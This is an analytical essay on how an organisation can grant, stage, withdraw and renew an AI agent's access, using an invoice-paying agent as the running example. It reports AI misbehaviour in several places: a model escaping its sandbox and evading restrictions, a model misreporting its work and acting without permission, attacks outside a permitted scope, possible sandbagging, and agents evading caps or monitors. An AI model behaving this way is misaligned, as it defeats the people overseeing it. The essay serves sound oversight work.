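The issuer of the certificate also matters. Feng and colleagues mention government agencies, nonprofit organisations and for-profit companies as possible issuers. In a 2009 study that Chan and colleagues cite, Edelman found that sites with TRUSTe's seal were less trustworthy than sites without it, and he blamed adverse selection. A site with poor practices has more to gain from a seal than one that people already trust, and a certifier that earns fees from applicants has little reason to turn such a site away. Private tests on a working agent would be a better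 safeguard than TRUSTe's checks, but the company should still ask who pays the certifier and how many applicants it has refused.

### Three rules for combining evidence

Suppose a rival vendor offers an agent and the company has four kinds of evidence about it. Assessors have scored each result by how well they think it supports letting the agent make payments under the $500 cap.

| Evidence | Score out of 100 | Meets the requirement for capped payments? | Most access it supports |
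|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of last year's invoices | 95 | Yes | Capped payments |
| 30,000 clean supervised payments | 95 | Yes | Capped payments |
| Tests with forged invoices | 90 | Yes | Capped payments |
| Doubtful invoices from a threatening supplier, of which it paid 40 in 1,000 | 60 | No | Drafting |

If every test must pass, the company refuses the request. If it weights the tests equally and sets a pass mark of 80, the agent scores 85 and may pay invoices. If the weakest evidence sets the tier, the agent may draft ledger entries but not pay anyone.

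The weighted score gives the worst answer here. Good results on ordinary invoices don't make up for giving in to threats, because a fraudster who discovers the weakness will send more threats. The scores are also somewhat arbitrary. The agent paid four times as many doubtful invoices as the company's limit allows, and that result doesn't determine whether it should score 60 or 20.

Requiring an agent to pass every test avoids this problem, but the company will wrongly refuse more sound agents as it adds tests. If a sound agent passes each test 99% of the time, and the results are independent, it has a 96% chance of passing four tests, an 82% chance of passing 20, and only a 61% chance of passing 50. This gives anyone who wants the agent approved a reason to run fewer tests. The extra tests also may not catch many more bad agents, since an agent that recognises one test may recognise the others.

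If the weakest evidence sets the tier, the company can keep a useful drafting agent despite a bad result on payments. The main danger is missing evidence. If nobody had tested the rival agent with threats, the table would have contained no weak result, and the company would have let the agent make payments. The company therefore has to list beforehand the kinds of evidence each tier needs, and deny access to that tier if any are missing.

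The invoice company could reasonably set an agent's tier according to the weakest kind of evidence, and average scores only within a kind, such as across several sets of forged invoices. A few findings, such as an agent altering its own payment log, should block all access whatever the other results.

In theory, Bayes' rule could replace all three rules, with each result raising or lowering the odds that the agent is sound. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) weighed evidence about Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar way, but they used labels such as "moderate" and "weak" confirmation instead of publishing numbers. The probabilities were too subjective, and the pieces of evidence overlapped, so multiplying the probabilities would have counted some of the evidence twice. The two reviewers who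 did this work found it useful because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but they didn't find the output directly useful.

### The verdict on the invoice agent

Suppose the company's own agent has met all its test requirements, including the one for pressure from suppliers, and its first 3,000 drafts contained no errors. The company makes three decisions:

| Action | Decision | Reason |
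|---|---|---|
| Draft ledger entries | Granted | 3,000 clean drafts support the tolerated rate of 1 in 1,000 |
| Pay invoices of up to $500 | Granted once 30,000 clean supervised payments exist | That record supports the tolerated rate of 1 in 10,000 |
| Change bank details | Refused | The required record would take 150 years |

A clerk approves each payment during the roughly 55 days of supervision, and any wrong payment the clerk stops counts as a failure. After one failure, the company can extend the period to about 47,000 payments, or 86 days.

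The refusal on bank details doesn't reflect badly on the agent, because even a perfect agent couldn't produce 30 million clean runs. The agent can still prepare the change and attach the supplier's letter for the clerk who makes the confirming phone call.

Clerks will continue to handle payments above $500 for now. Building a track record for the model on these payments would take 18 months, and the vendor will probably have replaced it by then.

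### Limiting harm in place of evidence

The verdicts differ because of the harm that a failure could do, since the agent is the same in each case. Combining the tolerated failure rate, $L/(N \times H)$, with the rule of three gives the number of clean runs the company needs:

$$n \approx \frac{3NH}{L}$$

With 200,000 invoices and a tolerated loss of $10,000, the company must observe 60 clean payments for each dollar of harm a wrong payment could cause. The $500 cap reduces that harm from $5,000 to $500, so the company needs 270,000 fewer clean payments. Unlike a record of clean payments, a cap limits the loss even if the company is completely wrong about the agent.

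Dividing by $N$ gives the length of the record in years, $3H/L$, which does not depend on the number of invoices. A busier company collects evidence faster, but it also needs a lower failure rate to keep its losses within the same limit. To approve changes to bank details after one clean year, the company would have to reduce the harm of a wrong change to about $3,300. With daily reports to suppliers, which cut the harm to $50,000, it would still have to wait 15 years. A stricter measure, such as holding all payments to a new account until the supplier confirms it, might reduce the harm enough, but then the confirmation would provide most of the safety.

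According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company similarly relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access. Alignment matters more once a model has wider access.

A limit on each action isn't enough if the agent can act very quickly. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The loss averaged only about $115 per order, so a $500 limit on the loss from each might not have helped much. A limit on the total could have stopped the losses early, whatever was wrong with the software. The limit on the invoice agent's total payments serves the same purpose.

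### An outside review of a safety case

Barrett and colleagues use the Knight Capital case to challenge Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by secretly pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. DeepMind argued that a model could do this only if it could hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans can and had a basic awareness of its own situation. It then used test results to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

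The reviewers doubted that severe harm requires so much stealth. They cited Knight Capital, where a single bad change reached an important system and the ordinary controls failed, without anyone having to hide anything. They made the same point about the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers.

They also found that basic parts of the case were missing. It didn't define "severe harm" or specify whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory. "Internal deployment" could have meant a research team or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The case relied on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which DeepMind was presumably working to improve, but it didn't explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it. The invoice company's form is meant to prevent similar gaps.

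The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini performed poorly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. They also could not rule out that the model had deliberately underperformed.

The review was adversarial, to counter the bias of people who want their own system approved. It judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, although the reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make such a decision or had written it only as research. They had little contact with DeepMind, so some of the missing analysis may exist in unpublished documents. They praised the case as unusually explicit and saw its gaps as typical of the field. These qualifications matter less to the criticism of undefined terms, because nobody can decide whether to rely on a claim without knowing what it covers.

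Time is a bigger obstacle. Six people worked on the review for about a day a week over three months, or four person-months, and completed one round of comments. A vendor could replace the model before a review like this ends. Reviewers could work faster if they examined the method once and then checked only what changed in each version, but Barrett and colleagues leave open whether a quicker cycle is possible.

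A long safety document can also be hard to use if it doesn't make a clear claim. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, runs to 217 pages and includes sections on independent external testing. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the report's length but complains that he often couldn't tell what a score meant. He also objects that it compares Argon with different earlier models on different measures, so that Argon always comes out ahead. If Google had named the comparison model before the tests, readers could tell whether Argon had improved or Google had picked a favourable baseline.

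### How far the promises of outside scrutiny have gone

Barrett and colleagues worked mostly from published documents, whereas an embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access to its staff and systems. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring in embedded evaluators with employee-like access, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. That month, OpenAI also agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls when it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, with five other companies.

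Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model come too late. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were at a much earlier stage of development, and many risks depend on the developer's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. An outsider who sees only the final version can't assess either.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations:

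| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developer's controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within an agreed scope, which is narrower than it had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
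| Goodfire | Models' internals during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

The assessors get more access than outsiders usually do. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI offers access to unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

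This still falls well short of an employee's access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with someone who isn't on an approved list. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

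OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It has legitimate secrets to protect, and a pilot is a reasonable way to begin. But a developer that approves the interview list can steer an assessment without editing the report. In October, OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers over their handling of sensitive information. It says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, while the researchers warned that the dismissals could discourage staff from speaking openly. Whatever the reason for the firings, employees may now hesitate to tell an assessor something that isn't in the documents.

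OpenAI has arguably met its commitment under the Accord, as Mowshowitz accepts, but it has not kept Altman's pledge. These assessments could give the invoice company some of the evidence it lacks about the vendor's model. The company should read the section on access before the conclusions, and it still has to test its own configuration.

### The refusal of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

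OpenAI's proposed guidelines include several parts of a good decision procedure: written dissents, approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and a way to pause a run or return to an earlier version. OpenAI also wants thresholds that block progress if a model recognises tests too often, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. The guidelines cover only training, but OpenAI has since said that it also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. All the proposed signatories work for OpenAI. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz says he would add the board and some technical staff.

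The same day, news came that OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that it was less aligned than GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

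OpenAI therefore refused the model because of how it tends to behave. A model can have both of the faults Jain named and still be very good at its work. The same faults would disqualify an invoice agent, since a company can't supervise the agent by sampling if it misreports its payments. This refusal, unlike the one on bank details, could change with the next version, and OpenAI hopes to train future models from the same base.

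Comparing a model with its predecessor avoids having to decide how much deception is acceptable in absolute terms, but it sets too low a standard if the predecessor was unsafe. GPT-6 Astra, which stayed available, had itself attacked targets outside its permitted scope in AISI's simulations. Each model in a series could be slightly better than the last and still be unfit to act alone.

### Mistakes in both directions

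GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old when OpenAI held back its successor, so customers missed an upgrade but still had a recent model to use. OpenAI acknowledges that its stricter requirements slow its releases. Even a correct refusal can have serious drawbacks, and a mistaken one has the same drawbacks without the benefit.

For the invoice company, suppose a proper check of one payment takes a clerk three minutes at $30 an hour, or $1.50. An agent that just meets the tolerated failure rate loses five cents per invoice on average, so checking every payment would cost 30 times the losses it could prevent. On expected cost alone, checking every payment under the $500 cap is worthwhile only if the agent fails more than 3 times in 1,000, yet the company tolerates only 1 failure in 10,000. Some margin is sensible, because failures can cluster and fraudsters adapt, but the finance director should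 know what it costs. Collecting the supervised record costs another $45,000 in checks.

Clerks working without the agent also make mistakes. If they would make 1 wrong payment in 1,000, then refusing an agent that makes 1 in 10,000 means 180 more wrong payments a year, or $90,000 at $500 each. If clerks instead approve the agent's proposals by reflex, the company pays for supervision but gets little of it. Frustrated staff may also set up automatic triggers that nobody has reviewed.

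The calculation is different for bank details. Suppose the company receives 500 requests a year, and each requires a ten-minute phone call that costs $5. Refusing to let the agent act alone then costs $2,500 a year. This would be a waste only if the agent diverted a supplier's payments less than once in 200 years. The company can't show that the agent is that reliable, and a mistaken refusal would cost it only the $2,500 a year.

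Wrongly approving an agent can cause harm that the expected loss leaves out. Suppliers who go unpaid bear part of it, though they had no say in the decision. After a year or two, the clerks who knew how to spot a bad invoice may have moved to other jobs, so the company can't restore supervision quickly. The company may also never recover a diverted payment, whereas it can usually reassess an agent it wrongly refused.

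Wrongful approvals are also easier to notice than wrongful refusals. When an approved agent causes a loss, investigators can trace it to the person who signed the approval, but nobody investigates the savings missed by refusing an agent. The person who signs therefore has a personal reason to refuse too often, just as the department that wants the agent has a reason to play down the risks.

The company can find out whether it was wrong to refuse an agent by letting the agent keep proposing payments while clerks decide whether to make them. Suppose that after six months the clerks have found no errors in the agent's 100,000 proposals, but have caught the bad proposals an auditor planted among them. Then the refusal was probably a mistake for small payments, and the company has spent about $150,000 on checks it didn't need.

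## Granting access in stages, withdrawing it and renewing it

The invoice company has agreed that its agent may pay small invoices once it has made 30,000 clean supervised payments. Many organisations introduce an agent in stages, each risking a little more harm and providing evidence that the stage before couldn't. The company also has to plan for withdrawing access, because the model, the tools and the invoices will change.

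### Four stages of access

For the invoice agent, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What the agent does | What the company learns for the first time | What entitles the agent to move up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | Processes live invoices, but its proposals go into a file while clerks do the real work | How it handles this month's invoices, including new kinds of fraud that a replay can't contain | It has met the test requirements, and clerks have looked into every case where they disagreed with it |
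| Action with approval | Proposes payments, which the system makes only after a clerk approves them | How suppliers and the payment system respond to its actions | 30,000 clean payments, with every wrong payment that a clerk stopped counted as a failure |
| Action within caps | Pays invoices of up to $500 alone | How it behaves without a clerk, and how many mistakes the clerks had been preventing | A longer clean record, in proportion to the higher cap |
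| Wider access | Pays larger invoices or new suppliers | How it handles larger and less familiar payments | Each further increase needs its own evidence |

A wrong payment does no harm in shadow operation, but the agent never has to deal with the results of its actions, as in a replay. Once clerks approve its proposals and the payments are real, a mistake can do harm and the agent has to deal with the results.

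A company gathers evidence about an agent more slowly once the agent can make payments up to a cap without approval. When payments need approval, a clerk checks every one. If the company then audits a random 10%, it needs ten payments to learn what it used to learn from one. It needs about 60 clean payments for each dollar of possible harm, so raising the cap from $500 to $1,000 requires 60,000 clean payments instead of 30,000. Collecting the other 30,000 takes 55 days and costs another $45,000 if a clerk still checks every payment after the agent makes it. With the 10% audit, it takes 18 months.

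Some actions should never reach the last stage. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) reserves standing permissions for routine, low-stakes tasks that are easy to reverse, and recommends permissions that adapt to the risk for high-stakes ones. On this principle, the agent can draft ledger entries alone indefinitely, but a clerk should continue to make any changes to bank details, however well the agent performs.

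### Rules for moving up and down

In most published schemes, an agent gains autonomy slowly and loses it quickly. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, grants autonomy separately for each class of task and withdraws it automatically when scores worsen, for example after a model upgrade. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), which covers agents that repair computer networks, requires sustained results on success rate and repair time. Repeated overrides by staff trigger a review and possibly a demotion. At the highest level, an agent may refine its own operating procedures. An approval tied to one configuration couldn't cover such an agent, because the agent would keep changing the configuration.

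Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, give more exact rules. Their start-up, Pheo, builds agents that learn from one professional's corrections. For each skill, they divide the agent's output into windows of equal size and calculate $\rho(W_t)$, the share of outputs in window $t$ that a person had to correct. To move up, the agent must meet two conditions:

$$\rho(W_t) < \rho(W_{t-3}) \quad\text{and}\quad \rho(W_t) \le \tau$$

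To be promoted, an agent must need fewer corrections than it did three windows earlier, and no more than a fixed limit $\tau$. If a reliable automatic quality score exists, enough of the agent's outputs must also pass it. A person must then authorise the promotion on the record, but demotion is automatic.

The requirement to improve makes sense for an apprentice but not for an agent that doesn't learn. An agent that needed no corrections in either window would fail it, because the second count must be lower than the first. An agent with a constant error rate would meet it by luck a little under half the time. The invoice company wipes its agent's memory after each batch, so it should drop this condition and keep the fixed limit.

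Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate can also mean reviewers have stopped looking, and they recommend periodically planting errors to check for this. They tested output quality in a small pilot, with 40 to 60 prompts per condition and another model as the judge, but didn't test whether their promotion rules prevent failures.

### A trust score from AWS

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a system that promotes agents on a score. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells the services that the design uses, and it reports no results from running it. The score covers an agent's last 50 actions and runs from 0 to 100:

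$$S = 0.25A + 0.20F + 0.20C + 0.20M + 0.15E$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $F$ safety, $C$ consistency, $M$ compliance and $E$ efficiency. The score determines the agent's tier:

| Tier | Score | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | Read and list records |
| Supervised | 41–70 | Also write, with a person approving high-risk actions |
| Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
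| Autonomous | 91–100 | Full access, with audits afterwards |

Every new agent starts on probation, however well it did in tests. To enter a tier, it must score five points above the tier's lower end and stay above that threshold for a whole window. It loses the tier only when its score falls to the lower end, so an agent near a boundary doesn't keep switching between tiers. An agent also moves down immediately if its safety score falls below a separate minimum.

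The enforcement is well designed. Software outside the agent checks every tool call and blocks those the tier forbids. When one agent delegates to another, the lowest tier in the chain applies. An operator can block all tool calls, typically within seconds.

The scoring is much weaker, mainly because 50 actions is a short record. By the rule of three, 50 actions without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 6%, whereas the invoice company tolerates a rate of 1 in 10,000. At one action per invoice, its agent would complete 50 actions in half an hour. AWS sets no minimum period for promotion, so an agent could go from probation to full access within a day.

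An agent on probation is scored on reading and listing records, which is poor evidence of how it would make payments. The tasks in later scoring windows may be almost as easy. If 40 of 200,000 invoices carry a forged notice of a new bank account, a window of 50 invoices has only a 1% chance of including one. AWS mixes artificial cases with known answers into live traffic, which would help if they included convincing forgeries. But each agent has a single score, so good work on ledger entries can still earn it access to bank details. The schemes that promote an agent separately for each skill or class of task avoid this problem.

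One grave failure may hardly change the agent's score. Suppose the agent handles 49 invoices correctly and then accepts a forged notice, causing $500,000 of harm. If that action scores zero on accuracy but full marks on the other four measures, the agent's score falls from 100 to 99.5. Even if the action scores zero on all five measures, the agent's score is still 98, well inside the top tier.

AWS added the safety minimum so that good results elsewhere can't hide a dangerous one. The minimum would help if the agent tried to use a forbidden tool or the software recognised a hidden instruction. But the software may not recognise any phrase in a politely worded forgery, and an agent with full access has permission to change bank details. The company therefore needs another rule that suspends the agent after any confirmed failure above a set amount of harm, whatever its score.

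An agent on probation can't misuse a payment system it can't reach, so its clean record doesn't show what it will do with more access, whether or not it intends to deceive. An agent that did want to wait for promotion before misbehaving could probably work out its tier, because the software hides the tools that the tier forbids.

AWS keeps scoring agents after promotion, which limits how long misconduct lasts. It also records the system's state before each action so that operators can reverse mistakes. This works for a ledger entry but not for money that has already left the account. The invoice company could limit the damage by introducing each new permission gradually. With 800 invoices a day and a $500 cap, an agent that began misbehaving once promoted could lose up to $400,000 on the first day. If the company let the agent pay only a random 5% of invoices without supervision for the first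 few weeks, it could lose at most $20,000 a day.

### OpenAI's long-running model

In July 2026, OpenAI published an account of how it had granted, paused and restored access to the long-running internal model that had found a way out of its sandbox. The model had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and a limited number of staff used it under monitoring.

The existing tests had missed how persistently the model would try to get around restrictions. Each step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence led to something that nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access and made four changes:

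- It built new tests from the failures it had seen.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions, because its models had been getting worse at this as sessions went on.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole session, instead of one action at a time, and can pause the work and alert the user.
- It gave users a clearer view of long sessions and more control over them.

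OpenAI tested the new safeguards by recreating "a small set" of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct than before, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. It then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it reported that it had not seen the model get around the safeguards in any serious way. It was still adjusting them to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

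The case is good evidence that limited, monitored use can reveal failures that tests miss. A developer has little reason to invent an embarrassing failure of its own tests, and Anthropic reported a similar experience after its 24-hour assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. The case also shows that restricting who uses a model doesn't necessarily restrict what the model can affect. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results the model had published on GitHub, but other people had already seen and built on them. These results were harmless, but confidential data would have been just as hard to take back.

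Most of the evidence that the repair worked is OpenAI's own unverified account. OpenAI doesn't publish how many situations it replayed, what share of misconduct the safeguards caught, or how it defines low severity. It says that the model's better results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use. But it changed the model, the monitoring and the users' controls at the same time, so outsiders can't tell which change helped.

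The replay also used failures that OpenAI already knew about, and the safeguards may work less well on new ones. Even for familiar failures, a small set of examples is weak evidence. If the safeguards caught all 30 serious actions in a set, they could still miss 1 in 10 such actions in later use. Even if OpenAI saw no later incidents, some could have occurred where it wasn't monitoring. In a pilot exercise, METR estimated that only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's more powerful models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*.

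The invoice company could follow the same steps after a failure. It could also set aside a third of the incidents, develop the repair using the rest, and then test the repaired agent on the ones it set aside.

### Changes that require a new approval

A record can be accurate and still not apply to the system that is now running. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, makes this distinction formally. A piece of evidence $e$ counts at time $t$ only if

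$$\text{Valid}(e,t) \wedge \text{Applicable}(e, X_t)$$

where $X_t$ is the current state of the system and its surroundings. The surroundings matter because an agent can lose the basis for its approval without changing at all. Shajari's example is a trading agent that passed its tests in normal markets and now faces a severe disruption. For the invoice company, a takeover that adds a thousand unfamiliar suppliers could have the same effect. Shajari, an independent researcher, tested the idea only in software connected to a simulated broker, and doesn't claim that it prevents harm in general.

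Applied to the invoice agent, the distinction gives these rules:

| Change | Does the old record still count? | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | In part, as far as the two versions make the same decisions | Repeat the tests and run both versions side by side |
| New tools | In part for existing actions, not at all for new ones | Test the new tool together with the permissions the agent already has |
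| New instructions | In full if tests find no change in behaviour, otherwise in part | Rerun the tests, even for one added sentence |
| Long accumulated memory | In part, and in full again if the company restores the approved memory | Test a copy that has the accumulated memory, or wipe it |
| New kind of task | In full for the old task, not at all for the new one | Start the new task in shadow operation |
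| Serious incident | Not at all until the company knows the cause, then usually in part | Suspend the permission involved and recheck earlier work |

New model versions are the most common problem. If the vendor releases one every three months and each must make 30,000 payments under supervision, clerks will have to approve every payment for about 55 of every 91 days. A side-by-side comparison can shorten the supervised period. Suppose the old and new versions process the same 50,000 invoices and make different decisions on 200. A clerk checks only those 200 and finds that the new version was wrong on three.

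On the other 49,800 invoices, the new version makes whatever mistakes the old one made. The old version made 30,000 payments without a mistake, which suggests it would make at most about five in 50,000. The new version might therefore make eight, which is more than the five the company tolerates, so its payments should still require approval for now. If it had made no new mistakes, the company could have applied most of the old record to it. The comparison shows little about rare forgeries, which the company still has to test separately.

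In AWS's design, any change to an agent's prompt, configuration or tool definitions starts a new round of tests, and one unauthorised tool call in an adversarial test blocks the release. AWS doesn't specify whether the trust score also restarts. If it doesn't, a new version could start with the full access granted to the previous one. If a vendor changes the model without notice, the tests might not start, which is another reason to require notice in the contract.

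After a serious incident, the company has to decide whether to count it as one more failure or treat it as a sign that its records are wrong. One ordinary wrong payment raises the number of payments it needs as evidence from 30,000 to about 47,000. But if investigators find that the agent had been splitting payments for weeks to avoid the cap, some payments were wrongly recorded as clean, and the company can't rely on any of the "clean" payments until it has rechecked them. A repaired agent is also a new configuration, so its old record only partly applies.

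### Stopping an agent and starting it again

A clerk who sees something wrong should be able to suspend the agent without waiting for an investigation, but only the finance director should be able to restore its access. Cancelling the agent's credentials may not be enough to stop it, because some organisations can cancel them at once but need more time to end a session that is already running, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*.

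Queued payments cause a similar problem. Shajari describes a system that authorises and queues an order just before the agent's trading limit falls. If the software that submits the order treats it as already approved, it will carry out a trade the agent no longer has authority to make. The invoice company's payment system should therefore check the agent's permission again at the moment it sends the money.

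The company also needs a way to work without the agent. Checking 800 invoices at three minutes each takes 40 hours, a full day's work for five clerks. A company that kept only one clerk would quickly build up a backlog and feel pressure to turn the agent back on. Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*, citing unnamed sources, reports that several US banks are preparing backup plans in case they have to shut an agent down. Banks are also limiting how long agents can keep working and putting passwords and activity records out of the agents' reach.

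Access can be restored in stages. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a model in training gained limited internet access. It restarted on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that during the pause, OpenAI had other agents look for weaknesses in the services that still connected its training environments to the internet, and they found flaws in almost every one.

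Anthropic has cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations of its agents until it is confident that it can control and track what they do, according to UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*. OpenAI set a similar condition for restoring internet access during training. These are sensible precautions, but an outsider can't check whether a developer is confident enough. The invoice company should write a specific condition for restoring access before it needs one. For example, it could require that the cause is known, that the repair passes when tested on the incidents the company set aside, and that the agent has handled 30,000 new payments under approval.

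### Expiry dates, owners and leftover permissions

The company's approval expires after 12 months even if nobody has noticed a change. The agent's credentials should expire on the same day, so that the payment system rejects them if nobody renews the approval.

Without an expiry date, temporary access easily becomes permanent. ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation* describes how this happens. A team tests an agent using an existing account, the agent goes into everyday use, and the original access stays active. The author, an executive at the software company JumpCloud, recommends giving every agent its own identity, a named owner in the business and regular reviews. He also advises companies to test how they would suspend an agent before they have to.

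Vendor surveys suggest that many organisations don't do this. Help Net Security reports on a survey published in September by Delinea (2026), which sells identity-security software. In it, 42% of IT and security leaders said their organisations had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended. Only 36% of IT respondents could always trace an AI tool's access to sensitive data back to the person who authorised it. A second Delinea (2026) report, published in October, found that oversight of AI agents was inconsistent and that 84% of organisations using AI in critical business applications had reported an AI-related issue in the past year.

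Delinea sells products that address these problems, so it has a reason to emphasise them, and the answers are self-reported. The 42% figure is evidence that leftover access is common, but it is weaker evidence of exactly how common, and it doesn't show how often that access leads to harm. However, *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a report that found the same weakness in dormant agents, which keep their credentials and access to company systems.

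A named owner is useful only while that person still does the job. If the finance director leaves, a clerk should go back to approving the agent's payments until a successor signs. When the company retires the agent, it has to remove the agent's own credentials, the tokens of any helper agents, and the automatic triggers that could restart it. The company should then attempt a small payment with the old credentials to confirm that the payment system rejects it.
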